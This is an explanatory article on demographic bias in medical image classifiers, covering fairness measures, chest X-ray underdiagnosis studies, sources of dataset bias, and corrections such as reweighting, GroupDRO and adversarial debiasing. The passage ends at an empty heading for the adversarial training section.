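# Reducing demographic bias in medical image classifiers, and why corrections can fail when labels are wrong

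## How an image classifier comes to treat groups differently

A medical image classifier is a program that uses an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the skin or retina, to estimate whether a patient has a given disease. It can be accurate for patients as a whole and still make more errors for women than for men, or for Black patients than for white ones. Researchers call this gap demographic bias. *Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging* (Ricci Lara, Echeveste and Ferrante, 2022) cites a classifier for diabetic eye disease that was trained on a severely imbalanced set of images and reached 73% accuracy for light-skinned people but only 60.5% for dark-skinned people.

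Two well-known techniques aim to shrink such gaps. Reweighting makes some training cases count for more than others. Adversarial debiasing trains the classifier so that a second program cannot predict the patient's group from the classifier's internal features. Both techniques depend on medical records for the outcome label (the diagnosis or finding recorded for an image) and usually also for the demographic label (the patient's sex, age band, race or skin type). Both kinds of label contain errors, and a correction that relies on wrong labels can fail or do harm.

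### From image to decision

Developers begin with a large collection of images, each with an outcome label of 1 (disease recorded) or 0 (no disease recorded). The classifier is usually a deep neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers, which turns an image's pixels into a score between 0 and 1. At the start the scores are meaningless. A loss function measures how far each score is from the label. A common choice, cross-entropy, gives a loss of −log(s) when the label is 1 and the score is s, and −log(1 − s) when the label is 0. For an image labeled 1, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes produce large losses. The training program goes through the whole collection many times, shifting every adjustable number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

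Ordinary training, which statisticians know as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the numbers that make the average loss over all n training images as small as possible:

(1/n) × Σ loss(score of image i, label of image i)

This formula does not include the patient's group. A group that supplies 6% of the images supplies 6% of the terms, so a solution that does slightly better on the other 94% and worse on that group can have a lower average loss. The formula also doesn't include the patient's true condition, so the network fits the label even when it is wrong.

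The classifier gives each patient a score and flags those whose score reaches a threshold that people choose. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but also causes more false alarms among healthy ones. Standard practice is to use one threshold for all patients, and much of the difference in how the classifier treats groups arises from sharing that threshold.

### Measures of a gap

Suppose that a classifier with a single threshold screens 1,000 patients from each of two groups. The counts are invented.

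| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 200 | 100 |
| of whom flagged | 160 | 68 |
| Healthy patients | 800 | 900 |
| of whom flagged | 80 | 45 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 80% | 68% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 10% | 5% |
| Share of all patients flagged | 24% | 11.3% |

The true positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity, is the share of sick patients whom the classifier flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy patients whom it flags. Equal opportunity requires the TPR to be the same in every group, and here the classifier falls short of that by 12 percentage points. Equalized odds is stricter because it also requires the FPR to be the same in every group.

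Demographic parity compares only the last row. It requires equal shares of positive predictions in each group, regardless of who is sick, which is often the wrong criterion for disease. Ricci Lara and colleagues give the example of a classifier that makes no errors on two groups of 20 patients, one with 8 sick members and the other with 4. It satisfies equal opportunity, with a TPR of 100% in both groups, but violates demographic parity because it flags 40% of one group and 20% of the other.

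Worst-group performance is the value of a measure in the group where that value is poorest, so the worst group can change with the measure. In the table, group B has the worst TPR, but group A has the worst accuracy, with 88% of decisions correct against 92.3% in B. B's accuracy is higher because it has more healthy people, who are easy to classify correctly. A developer who looked only at accuracy would try to improve results for group A while the classifier kept missing a third of the sick people in group B.

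All of these measures depend on the threshold, unlike the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. The two invented groups differ in TPR and FPR but could have the same AUROC. If, on a suitable scale, the scores of the sick and of the healthy form bell curves of equal width, both columns correspond to an AUROC of about 0.93. Group B's scores are lower, so fewer of its patients, sick or healthy, reach the shared threshold. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) base their whole analysis on the distinction between poor ranking and shifted scores, since the two need different repairs. Poor ranking in one group requires a better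 model, while a shift in scores can be corrected by changing the threshold, without retraining.

A classifier is calibrated if, at every score, the score matches the share of patients who are sick. For example, about 30 in 100 patients with a score of 0.3 should be sick. A classifier can be calibrated for one group and poorly calibrated for another.

These requirements conflict when disease is more common in one group. If the threshold for group B is lowered until its rates match those of group A, 80% and 10%, the classifier flags 80 sick and 90 healthy patients in group B. Equalized odds then holds, but 47% of flagged patients in group B are sick, compared with 67% in group A. Ricci Lara and colleagues note that a classifier can seldom be maximally fair in outcomes, opportunities and calibration at the same time. Someone therefore has to decide which error matters most for the task.

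### The 2021 study of chest X-rays

In triage, where a program sorts patients by urgency, the most serious error is plausibly classifying a sick patient as healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied this error in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, and later work on bias in medical imaging often cites their result. They used three public American collections: MIMIC-CXR, with 371,858 images from a Boston hospital; CheXpert, with 223,648 from Stanford; and ChestX-ray14, with 112,120 from the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A fourth dataset pooled all three. Sex and age were available in every dataset, but race and type of insurance were available only in MIMIC-CXR.

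On each dataset they trained a 121-layer network five times from different random starting points. Besides the individual diseases, the network learned to predict a "no finding" label, which is 1 when no disease label is positive. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the false positive rate of "no finding", the share of patients with a recorded finding whom the classifier labelled "no finding". (A false positive for "no finding" is a missed disease, so in the invented table the underdiagnosis rates would be 20% and 32%.) They used the same threshold for all groups and chose it to maximise the F1 score, which balances how many true cases a classifier finds against how many of its positive calls are right. The classifiers were good by the standards of the time, with average AUROCs between 0.805 and 0.859.

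In MIMIC-CXR the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*, the study's preprint by Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, reports the same pattern for sex and youth in CheXpert and the pooled data, although in CheXpert the most affected age group was 20 to 40 and the rate for women was only slightly higher than for men. In the NIH data, the rates were highest among men and patients over 80. The age result is weak evidence, because only 37 test images of patients over 80 had the "no finding" label.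 The NIH hospital also admits only patients whose illness its institutes are studying.

A group's scarcity in the training data does not explain all of this. White patients made up 68% of those with a recorded race in MIMIC-CXR and Hispanic patients 6%, but women made up 48%. *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier paper by the same group, found women to be the less favoured sex in all four of its datasets, although each had only slightly fewer women than men.

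Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also looked at the opposite error, overdiagnosis, where the classifier reports disease in a patient whose images have none recorded. Groups with high rates of underdiagnosis had low rates of overdiagnosis. If the classifier were just worse at reading some patients' images, both errors should be more common for them, so the researchers concluded that it was selectively classifying patients in the underdiagnosed groups as healthy. That inference seems right, but a shared threshold also produces this pattern when one group's scores are lower than another's, as in the invented table.

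Later measurements suggest that racial differences in error rates come from the threshold. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) repeated the "no finding" task on MIMIC-CXR and again found that Black patients were underdiagnosed more often than white patients at a fixed threshold, with no significant difference in AUROC or calibration error. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models covering 13 findings and nine image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for a simpler classifier to use). No model showed a significant race difference in AUROC at either of the two hospitals that recorded race. But the false positive rate for findings differed significantly by race in 107 of the models at one hospital, by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding, and in 54 at the other, by a median of 6. The group with the fewest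 false alarms also tended to have the lowest sensitivity. For age, however, the 2022 paper found much lower AUROCs in older patients, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

The gaps persist in newer kinds of model. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, examined CheXzero, which learns from X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports and uses no outcome labels. On MIMIC-CXR it too underdiagnosed women, younger adults and Black patients more often, and the underdiagnosis rates of women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. On 666 CheXpert images it detected three findings about as well as board-certified radiologists or better, but its gaps between groups were clearly larger than theirs. Training without outcome labels evidently did not remove the bias, though the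 reports also contain physicians' judgements. There is less evidence outside chest imaging. *Evaluate underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis bias of deep learning model* (2023) describes similar gaps for women and people under 60 in glaucoma diagnosis, based on a single dataset.

One group's scores may be lower because disease is less common in that group. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), who doubt that the 2021 design can separate a biased model from wrong labels, report differences of this kind among women in CheXpert in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*. Over the age of 40, the share of images with "no finding" was 7% for white women and 9% for both Asian and Black women. Under 40, it was 15% for white, 14% for Asian and 21% for Black women. A network that detects signs of youth in an X-ray therefore has good statistical grounds for leaning towards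 "no finding", and with one threshold for everyone, it will miss disease more often in young patients.

### Three ways a dataset can mislead

Drukker, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, count 29 sources of bias, from data collection to the use of the finished model. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, set aside errors from poor training and examine what even a perfect model would learn from a biased dataset. Their approach is more useful than a list for choosing a remedy.

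Their scheme starts from a patient's true condition, which nobody observes directly. The condition leaves traces in the image and also gives rise, through some diagnostic process, to the outcome label. The patient's group leaves traces of its own in the image, such as skin colour or the marks of a particular hospital's scanner. A dataset is unbiased in their sense if the traces of the group add nothing to the prediction once the traces of the disease are known:

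P(label | disease traces, group traces) = P(label | disease traces)

This equality breaks if group membership affects, directly or indirectly, whether a patient has the condition, how the disease looks or which label the image gets. Ordinary training will then teach the network to use traces of group membership in the image, because doing so lowers its loss.

In the first path, the disease is more common in one group's images than in another's. Jones and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts biopsy results from photographs of skin lesions. Its data include only patients who reach a dermatology clinic. If racial groups differ in their access to such clinics, the share of malignant lesions in each group's images reflects access as well as biology, and the classifier will over- or underdiagnose when used where access is more equal.

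The same disease can also look different in different groups. If one region refers patients for ultrasound early and another refers them late, their scans show the disease at different stages, and the network learns to associate each appearance with the marks left by that region's scanners. Jones and colleagues think it is unclear whether any training method can correct this in general, so better data may be the only solution.

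The difference can also come from the labelling. Many large X-ray collections take their labels from software that reads the radiologist's report. If the software processes English reports well and Spanish reports poorly, patients whose reports are in Spanish will get wrong labels more often, even when their lungs are in the same condition. This is the hardest of the three cases to study, because the labels used to check the classifier for errors come from the same faulty process.

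None of these paths is unfair in itself. Age raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, so a classifier that reads brain scans ought to use it, and forcing it to ignore age would make it worse. As a rough test, Jones and colleagues propose asking whether the path would still exist in an unbiased clinic. Alzheimer's disease would still be more common in old age, but unequal access to a dermatologist would not persist. However, a fair case and an unfair one can produce identical data. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), Jones and Glocker write that for any training set one can construct opposing causal accounts that fit it equally well, with the same correction being right under one and wrong under the other. No fairness measure computed from the images and labels can determine which account is true without knowledge of how the hospital gathered and labelled its data.

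### How easily a model can tell the groups apart

A network can treat two groups differently only if the image gives it some way to distinguish them. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, named this property subgroup separability: the ease with which a model can identify a patient's group from the image. Its role follows from a basic rule of probability. For an image x, a label y and groups a,

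p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) × p(a | x)

The first factor is the relation between image and label within one group. The second is the probability that the patient belongs to that group, given the image. If the image clearly reveals the patient's group, the second factor is close to 1 for that group and close to 0 for the rest, so the network can learn a separate rule for each group. If the image contains no information about the group, the second factor equals the group's share of the dataset, and the network applies the same weighted average of the groups' rules to every patient.

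To measure separability, the three authors trained classifiers to predict the group instead of the disease and recorded their AUROC, averaged over ten runs. Each comparison had two groups: male and female, under 60 and older, white and non-white, or lighter and darker skin types.

| Images (dataset) | Sex | Age | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (PAPILA) | 0.642 | 0.812 | – |
| Skin (HAM10000) | 0.723 | 0.803 | – |
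| Skin (Fitzpatrick17k) | – | – | 0.891 |
| Chest X-ray (CheXpert) | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| Chest X-ray (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.951 |

The scores range from 0.64 for predicting sex from retinal images to about 0.98 for predicting it from chest X-rays. The lowest score is also the least certain, since PAPILA is the smallest of the datasets and its result varied more between runs (a standard deviation of 0.057, against 0.008 for sex in MIMIC-CXR). Classifiers can also detect demographic information that human readers miss. On 480 chest X-rays, Yang and colleagues found that three experienced radiologists could judge sex fairly well but did barely better than chance on race, while a simple classifier using CheXzero's internal features identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78.

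A model whose features separate demographic groups well can treat those groups differently, but high separability doesn't show that it does. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, built disease classifiers on different layers of Rad-DINO, a large pretrained X-ray network, and measured how well a patient's group could be predicted from each version's features. Sex could be predicted almost perfectly in every version, with AUROCs of 0.987 to 0.999. Race was hardest to predict in the version that used only early layers, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.88 compared with roughly 0.95 in the others, but that version had the largest performance gaps between groups.

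## Reweighting, resampling and training for the worst-off group

Reweighting changes the average that ordinary training minimises by giving each case i a weight w:

(1/n) × Σ w(i) × loss(score of image i, label of image i)

A case with a weight of 2 affects training as much as two identical cases with a weight of 1. Resampling has the same effect on average. It leaves the loss unchanged and draws cases with probabilities proportional to their weights, so some images appear several times in one pass through the data and others not at all. The methods differ mainly in how they set the weights.

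### Weights set in advance

Suppose a hospital has training images from 1,000 patients. Group A has 800 patients, 400 of them labeled positive for a disease, and group B has 200, 40 of them labeled positive. The recorded disease rate is therefore 50% in A, 20% in B and 44% overall.

The simplest scheme balances the groups by size. With n patients in K groups, each patient in a group of size n(g) gets the weight n / (K × n(g)), which is 1,000 / (2 × 800) = 0.625 in A and 2.5 in B. Each group then has a total weight of 500. Within B, sick and healthy patients get the same weight, so B's positive rate is still 20%.

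Kamiran and Calders (2011) had a different imbalance in mind in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. They were writing about decisions such as hiring, where past discrimination distorts the labels, and they measured discrimination as the difference between two groups' positive rates (30 percentage points in the example). One of their remedies, which they call reweighing, gives a patient of group a with label y the weight

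w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

The numerator is the share of patients who would be in this group and have this label if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is the share who actually are. For positive patients in B, the expected share is 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.088 and the observed share is 0.04, so the weight is 2.2.

A third scheme gives the same total weight to every combination of group and label, here called a cell. Much of the computer-vision research on this problem balances cells rather than whole groups.

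| | No weights | Balancing by group size | Reweighing | Balancing cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of A-positive (400 patients) | 1 | 0.625 | 0.88 | 0.625 |
| Weight of A-negative (400) | 1 | 0.625 | 1.12 | 0.625 |
| Weight of B-positive (40) | 1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 6.25 |
| Weight of B-negative (160) | 1 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.56 |
| Total weight, A and B | 800, 200 | 500, 500 | 800, 200 | 500, 500 |
| Positive rate, A and B | 50%, 20% | 50%, 20% | 44%, 44% | 50%, 50% |
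| Effective number of patients | 1,000 | 640 | 923 | 441 |

Reweighing removes the statistical link between group and diagnosis by bringing both groups to a 44% positive rate, but it leaves B with a fifth of the total weight. Balancing by group size gives the two groups equal weight but doesn't remove the link between group and diagnosis.

For learning methods that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders use the weights to decide how many cases to sample from each combination of group and label. In the example, the new training set would contain 352 A-positive, 448 A-negative, 88 B-positive and 112 B-negative cases, with some patients duplicated and others left out. These patients can be chosen at random or by starting with borderline cases, those closest to a preliminary model's decision boundary. In their experiments, the borderline version was among the methods that reduced discrimination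 most with the least loss of accuracy.

### What the weights assume and what they cost

The justification for weights comes from importance sampling, which Byrd and Lipton (2018) summarise in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*. A sample from one population, p, can be used to estimate averages for another population, q, if each case x gets the weight q(x)/p(x). Every set of weights therefore implies a target population. When a developer balances by group size, half of the target population belongs to group B. When a developer uses reweighing, the disease is equally common in both groups of the target population. If people in B actually have the disease less often, the population implied by reweighing doesn't exist, and a classifier that can tell the groups apart from their images will learn scores that are too high for B and slightly too low for A.

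Reweighing makes more sense when the difference between groups comes from the labelling. Kamiran and Calders describe a survey of patients in several hospitals, where the interviewer around Eindhoven is quicker than the others to diagnose anxiety. A model trained on the survey would predict anxiety more often for people in Eindhoven. Anyone who reweighs these data assumes that the difference is more likely to come from the labelling than from the patients, and they cannot confirm that assumption from the data alone.

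Reweighting also depends on the images in each cell being typical of the patients they represent. If the 40 sick patients in B all came from one clinic that sees advanced disease, a larger weight would help the classifier recognise advanced disease in B but not early disease. All of these schemes also treat the recorded labels as correct.

Unequal weights increase variance, because when a few cases carry much of the weight, the result depends heavily on which patients happened to be in the dataset. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is the number of equally weighted cases that would give an average of about the same precision. In the example, it falls from 1,000 to 923 with reweighing, 640 with balancing by group size and 441 with balancing by cell. In the last case, the 40 sick patients in B carry a quarter of the total weight, and one unusual image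 among them counts as much as ten images of sick patients in A.

Some methods lower the weight of some majority cases more than others. *Adversarial Reweighting Guided by Wasserstein Distance for Bias Mitigation*, by Zhao, Fabbrizzi and colleagues (2023), keeps every minority case at a weight of 1 and reduces the majority's total weight to equal the minority's. Majority cases whose internal features resemble those of the minority keep more of their weight. In the example, the 800 patients in A would share a total weight of 200, with the most weight going to those whose features are most like those of B's patients.

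### Weights that follow the loss

Fixed weights use scarcity as a stand-in for difficulty, which is often wrong. Women supply nearly half the images in MIMIC-CXR, so balancing by sex would hardly change their weight, although the classifiers trained on it miss disease in women more often. GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, uses the classifier's current losses to set the weights. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) introduced the widely used version in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Its aim is to make the average loss of the worst-off group as small as possible:

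minimise, over all networks, the largest of the groups' average losses

The algorithm alternates between updating the groups' weights and updating the network:

1. Start with equal weights for all groups.
2. Measure each group's average loss with the current network.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(step × loss), where the step is a small positive number.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
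5. Adjust the network to lower the weighted loss, with each group's weight shared equally among its cases, and return to the second step.

Suppose that groups A and B start with weights of 0.5 each, their losses are 0.3 and 0.8, and the step size is 0.1. The first update multiplies A's weight by 1.030 and B's by 1.083, and dividing by their sum gives 0.49 and 0.51. If the losses stayed the same, the weights would be 0.38 and 0.62 after ten updates. In practice, B's loss falls as its weight rises, and the weights stop shifting when the worst-off groups have about the same loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which put all the weight on the worst group at each step, was unstable.

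They compared three ways of training on image and text benchmarks, treating each cell as a group. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. A network can score well on average on these two datasets by using the background or the person's sex as a shortcut. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a clue to a contradiction.

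| Accuracy in the worst cell | Ordinary training | Fixed weights | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, fixed weights achieved most of the gain. On MultiNLI they hurt performance, because the network fitted the rarest group extremely well at the expense of the others. GroupDRO avoids this by no longer giving a group extra weight once its loss is low. In simple models with a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, some set of fixed weights always gives the same result as GroupDRO, but finding it requires solving the GroupDRO problem first. For deep networks, such weights may not exist.

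GroupDRO can keep shifting weight towards a group without improving the model's performance on it. This happens when the group's loss is high because its images are inherently harder to read or its labels are less reliable, rather than because it had too little influence on training. The loss then stays high however much weight the group gets, so the algorithm continues to add more.

A network can also do well on a small group's training images but badly on new ones. In one GroupDRO model for Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points between training and test images in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n(g) to each group's loss, where n(g) is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant that the developer tunes. This term is about three times as large for a group of 40 as for one of 400, so training gives the smaller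 group more weight than its loss alone would. The change raised accuracy in the worst-off Waterbirds group from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### Training without demographic labels

GroupDRO and the fixed schemes need a demographic label for every training case, which hospitals often don't have. Just Train Twice, by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), uses a classifier's mistakes instead. The developer first trains an ordinary classifier for only a limited number of passes, because with enough training it would fit every training case and make no mistakes on them. The developer then trains a second classifier on a dataset that repeats each case the first one got wrong several times and includes every other case once.

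The method assumes that early mistakes are concentrated where a shortcut fails. For example, doctors often treat pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain. As Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council*, a network may learn to recognise the drain, which is easier to see than the collapse. Its mistakes would then include many untreated patients, to whom the second classifier should give more weight. But Luo and colleagues also report that such two-stage methods are highly sensitive to how far the first model has trained, and that wrong guesses at the first stage add noise to the second. They warn that related methods, which adjust weights during a single round of training, may overcorrect, because a network that learns mostly from exceptions to the shortcut could adopt the opposite shortcut.

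Liu and colleagues tested Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and a set of online comments. It raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage points over ordinary training, three quarters of the gain that GroupDRO achieved with full group labels. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found a much smaller gain on versions of the same four datasets. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method, including ordinary training, and chose the best by its worst-group accuracy on separate validation data. Ordinary training then averaged 73.5% in the worst group and Just Train Twice 74.1%. Balancing cells by weighted sampling reached 78.4% and GroupDRO 80.5%. GroupDRO's lead over weighted sampling came mostly from MultiNLI.

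Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the baseline was tuned. On CelebA, ordinary training classified 47.8% of the worst group correctly in the 2019 comparison, but 79.7% with Idrissi and colleagues' settings. Careful tuning can therefore provide a large part of the benefit credited to special methods. That tuning also needs demographic labels, at least for the validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points depending on the method, and by almost 20 for Just Train Twice.

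Adversarially reweighted learning replaces the list of mistakes with a second model. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) train a classifier to lower the weighted loss while an opposing model, the adversary, sets the weights to raise it. The adversary works from the outcome labels and from features other than the protected ones, so it has to find kinds of cases with high losses rather than pick out individual cases. Lahoti and colleagues report higher AUROCs for the worst-off groups on several datasets. On chest X-rays, however, *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* reports that this method, Just Train Twice and GroupDRO all did no better than balancing by group size.

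### Why weights can stop working

All these methods change the terms summed in the training loss, and a large network can often bring every term close to zero. To see what happens then, Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. They weighted by class, not by demographic group, but the mechanism is the same. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear relation to that number. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weights but different random starting points. The comparison favours the first figure, because each weighting's answer was a majority vote of nine networks, but the weights evidently mattered no more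 than the random starting points did. The result also held when the researchers flipped 5% of the training labels, because the network could fit those as well.

Part of the reason is that fitting every case exactly is like solving a system of equations. Weighting a case is like multiplying both sides of one equation by a constant, which doesn't change the solution. Weights matter only if no exact solution exists and the model has to fit some cases imperfectly.

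A network with more parameters than training cases has many exact solutions. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, under certain conditions, the weights don't affect which one training reaches. Their argument is simplest for a linear model with a squared-error loss. Each training step adds some combination of the training images to the model's parameters. Weights change the proportions of that combination but cannot add anything else to it. If the images are linearly independent, only one of the parameter settings that such steps can reach fits every label, so all weightings that bring the training loss to zero end at that setting. The proof covers weights that change during training, as in GroupDRO, provided that they settle at positive values. Zhai and colleagues checked the result on six images of handwritten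 digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed weights and GroupDRO all ended with the same parameters.

With cross-entropy, training has no end point, since higher confidence always lowers the loss a little further. Let m be the margin, the amount by which the raw output for a case lies on the correct side of the boundary. For large m the loss is about exp(−m). A weight w turns this into

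w × exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w))

so weighting a case is equivalent to reducing its margin by log w. A weight of 100 is worth 4.6. In the 1,000-patient example, reweighing makes a sick patient in B count 2.5 times as much as one in A, which is worth 0.9. These amounts are fixed while the margins keep growing, so their influence fades. In a linear model the boundary approaches the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest cases on either side, and its position depends on where those cases are, not on what they weigh. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) develop the theory for deep networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

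Losing the weights' effect does the most harm when the data contain a shortcut. For *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing size with cell-balancing weights. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of test images in its worst cell. Networks large enough to fit every training image misclassified more than 60% in theirs, although their average error was lower. The researchers argue that this happens because training tends towards the solution that requires the least memorising. On Waterbirds, a network that relies on the background has to memorise only the 240 birds that appear in the wrong surroundings, while one that relies on the bird itself, which is harder to recognise, has to memorise difficult images from every cell. In simulations, the harm from larger models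 disappeared when there were as many exceptions as typical cases.

### What early stopping and regularisation change

Weights can keep their effect if the network never fits all its training cases. One way to prevent a perfect fit is early stopping, which ends training after a few passes. Another is an L2 penalty, which adds to the loss a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters and so discourages the large values that very confident scores require. Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 experiments show how much this matters for GroupDRO:

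| Accuracy in the worst cell | Ordinary training, CelebA | GroupDRO, CelebA | Ordinary training, Waterbirds | GroupDRO, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, full training | 41.1% | 41.1% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

On CelebA, GroupDRO did not help until something stopped the network from fitting every training example. On Waterbirds, it kept some of its effect even when the network fitted them all. Regularisation without group weights increased errors in the rare groups, because a network that has to make some errors makes them where they add least to the average loss.

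The penalty has to be strong for the weights to have much effect. Zhai and colleagues proved for very wide networks with squared-error loss that if the training loss can still fall below some small value ε, the outputs of the weighted, regularised network differ from those of an ordinary one only by an amount on the order of √ε. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the weights' influence but that dropout, a different kind of regularisation, did not. They were uneasy about the remedy because the strength of the correction then depends on a setting that has nothing to do with fairness. A developer who chooses a weight of 2.2 has no formula for the penalty that would give that weight its intended effect.

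These results are less worrying for a network that trains only briefly. Byrd and Lipton's language model needed more than 100 passes through the training data before the effect of extreme weights settled, while developers usually fine-tune such models for three or four. Zhai and colleagues' proofs also assume linear or very wide networks and unlimited training. A sensible check for a medical classifier is the training loss in each group. If it is near zero in every group, reweighting probably no longer has any effect.

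Discarding cases works where weighting them fails, because the decision boundary no longer has to fit the discarded cases. Sagawa and colleagues cut every cell of CelebA to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the images. A large network trained on these images had a worst-cell error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best weighted network, and the two had about the same average error. In Idrissi and colleagues' tests, removing regularisation and early stopping lowered worst-group accuracy by 12 points for weighted sampling, 10 for GroupDRO and only 1.5 for discarding. They point out that stopping weighted training early is itself a kind of discarding. Their best weighted model for CelebA stopped after three passes, having seen only 44% of the majority images. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers a theoretical reason for the benefit. When extreme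 cases are fairly common, the larger group has more of them, and they push the boundary towards the smaller group.

In the 1,000-patient example, cutting every cell to 40 would leave only 160 patients. It is doubtful that a network could learn a subtle finding from so few, and Idrissi and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks may be too easy. A less wasteful method splits the training data in two. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) trains the network's feature layers on one part and retrains the final classifying layer on the other, which the feature layers were not trained on. This method matched or beat GroupDRO on image and text benchmarks, and only the proportion of the split needed tuning.

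Zhai and colleagues describe another option, a loss function that falls like 1/m^α instead of exp(−m) when the margin m is large. Multiplying this loss by a weight w has the same effect as dividing the margin by w^(1/α), rather than subtracting a constant from it, so the weight's influence doesn't fade as margins grow.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that ordinary training involves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a shortcut and its error on new data from the same source, and that using the shortcut can improve performance. If a hospital's validation images contain the same shortcut as its training images, a developer who picks the model with the lowest average error may therefore pick one that relies on the shortcut, however the training examples were weighted.

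## Adversarial debiasing and the removal of demographic information

Reweighting changes how much each patient counts in training, but the network can still use anything in the image. Adversarial debiasing removes information about the patient's group from the network's internal features, the list of numbers from which the last layers calculate the diagnosis. This is meant to prevent the classifier from treating patients differently because of their race or sex.

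### Race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that ordinary neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, although radiologists have generally assumed that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. The AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the same source and 0.91 to 0.98 on patients from other hospitals. It was up to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

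The researchers found no simple explanation for how the networks predicted race. Body mass index alone predicted it with an AUROC of only 0.55, and a model combining age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. In most cases, the networks predicted race almost as well from a ninth of the image as from the whole image. They could also predict it from images filtered to keep only the finest detail, which the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise as X-rays.

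If a network can detect race this easily, it can use any link between race and diagnosis in the training data as a shortcut. But Gichoya and colleagues doubted that removing the racial information would work, because the signal survived lower resolution, added noise, filtering and masking. These tests altered the images, so they are only indirect evidence about adversarial debiasing, which changes what the network computes from an unaltered image. Race may also be harder to detect in other kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race much less well. The race predictions seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups, and they did not carry over well to other institutions.

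### Training against an opponent

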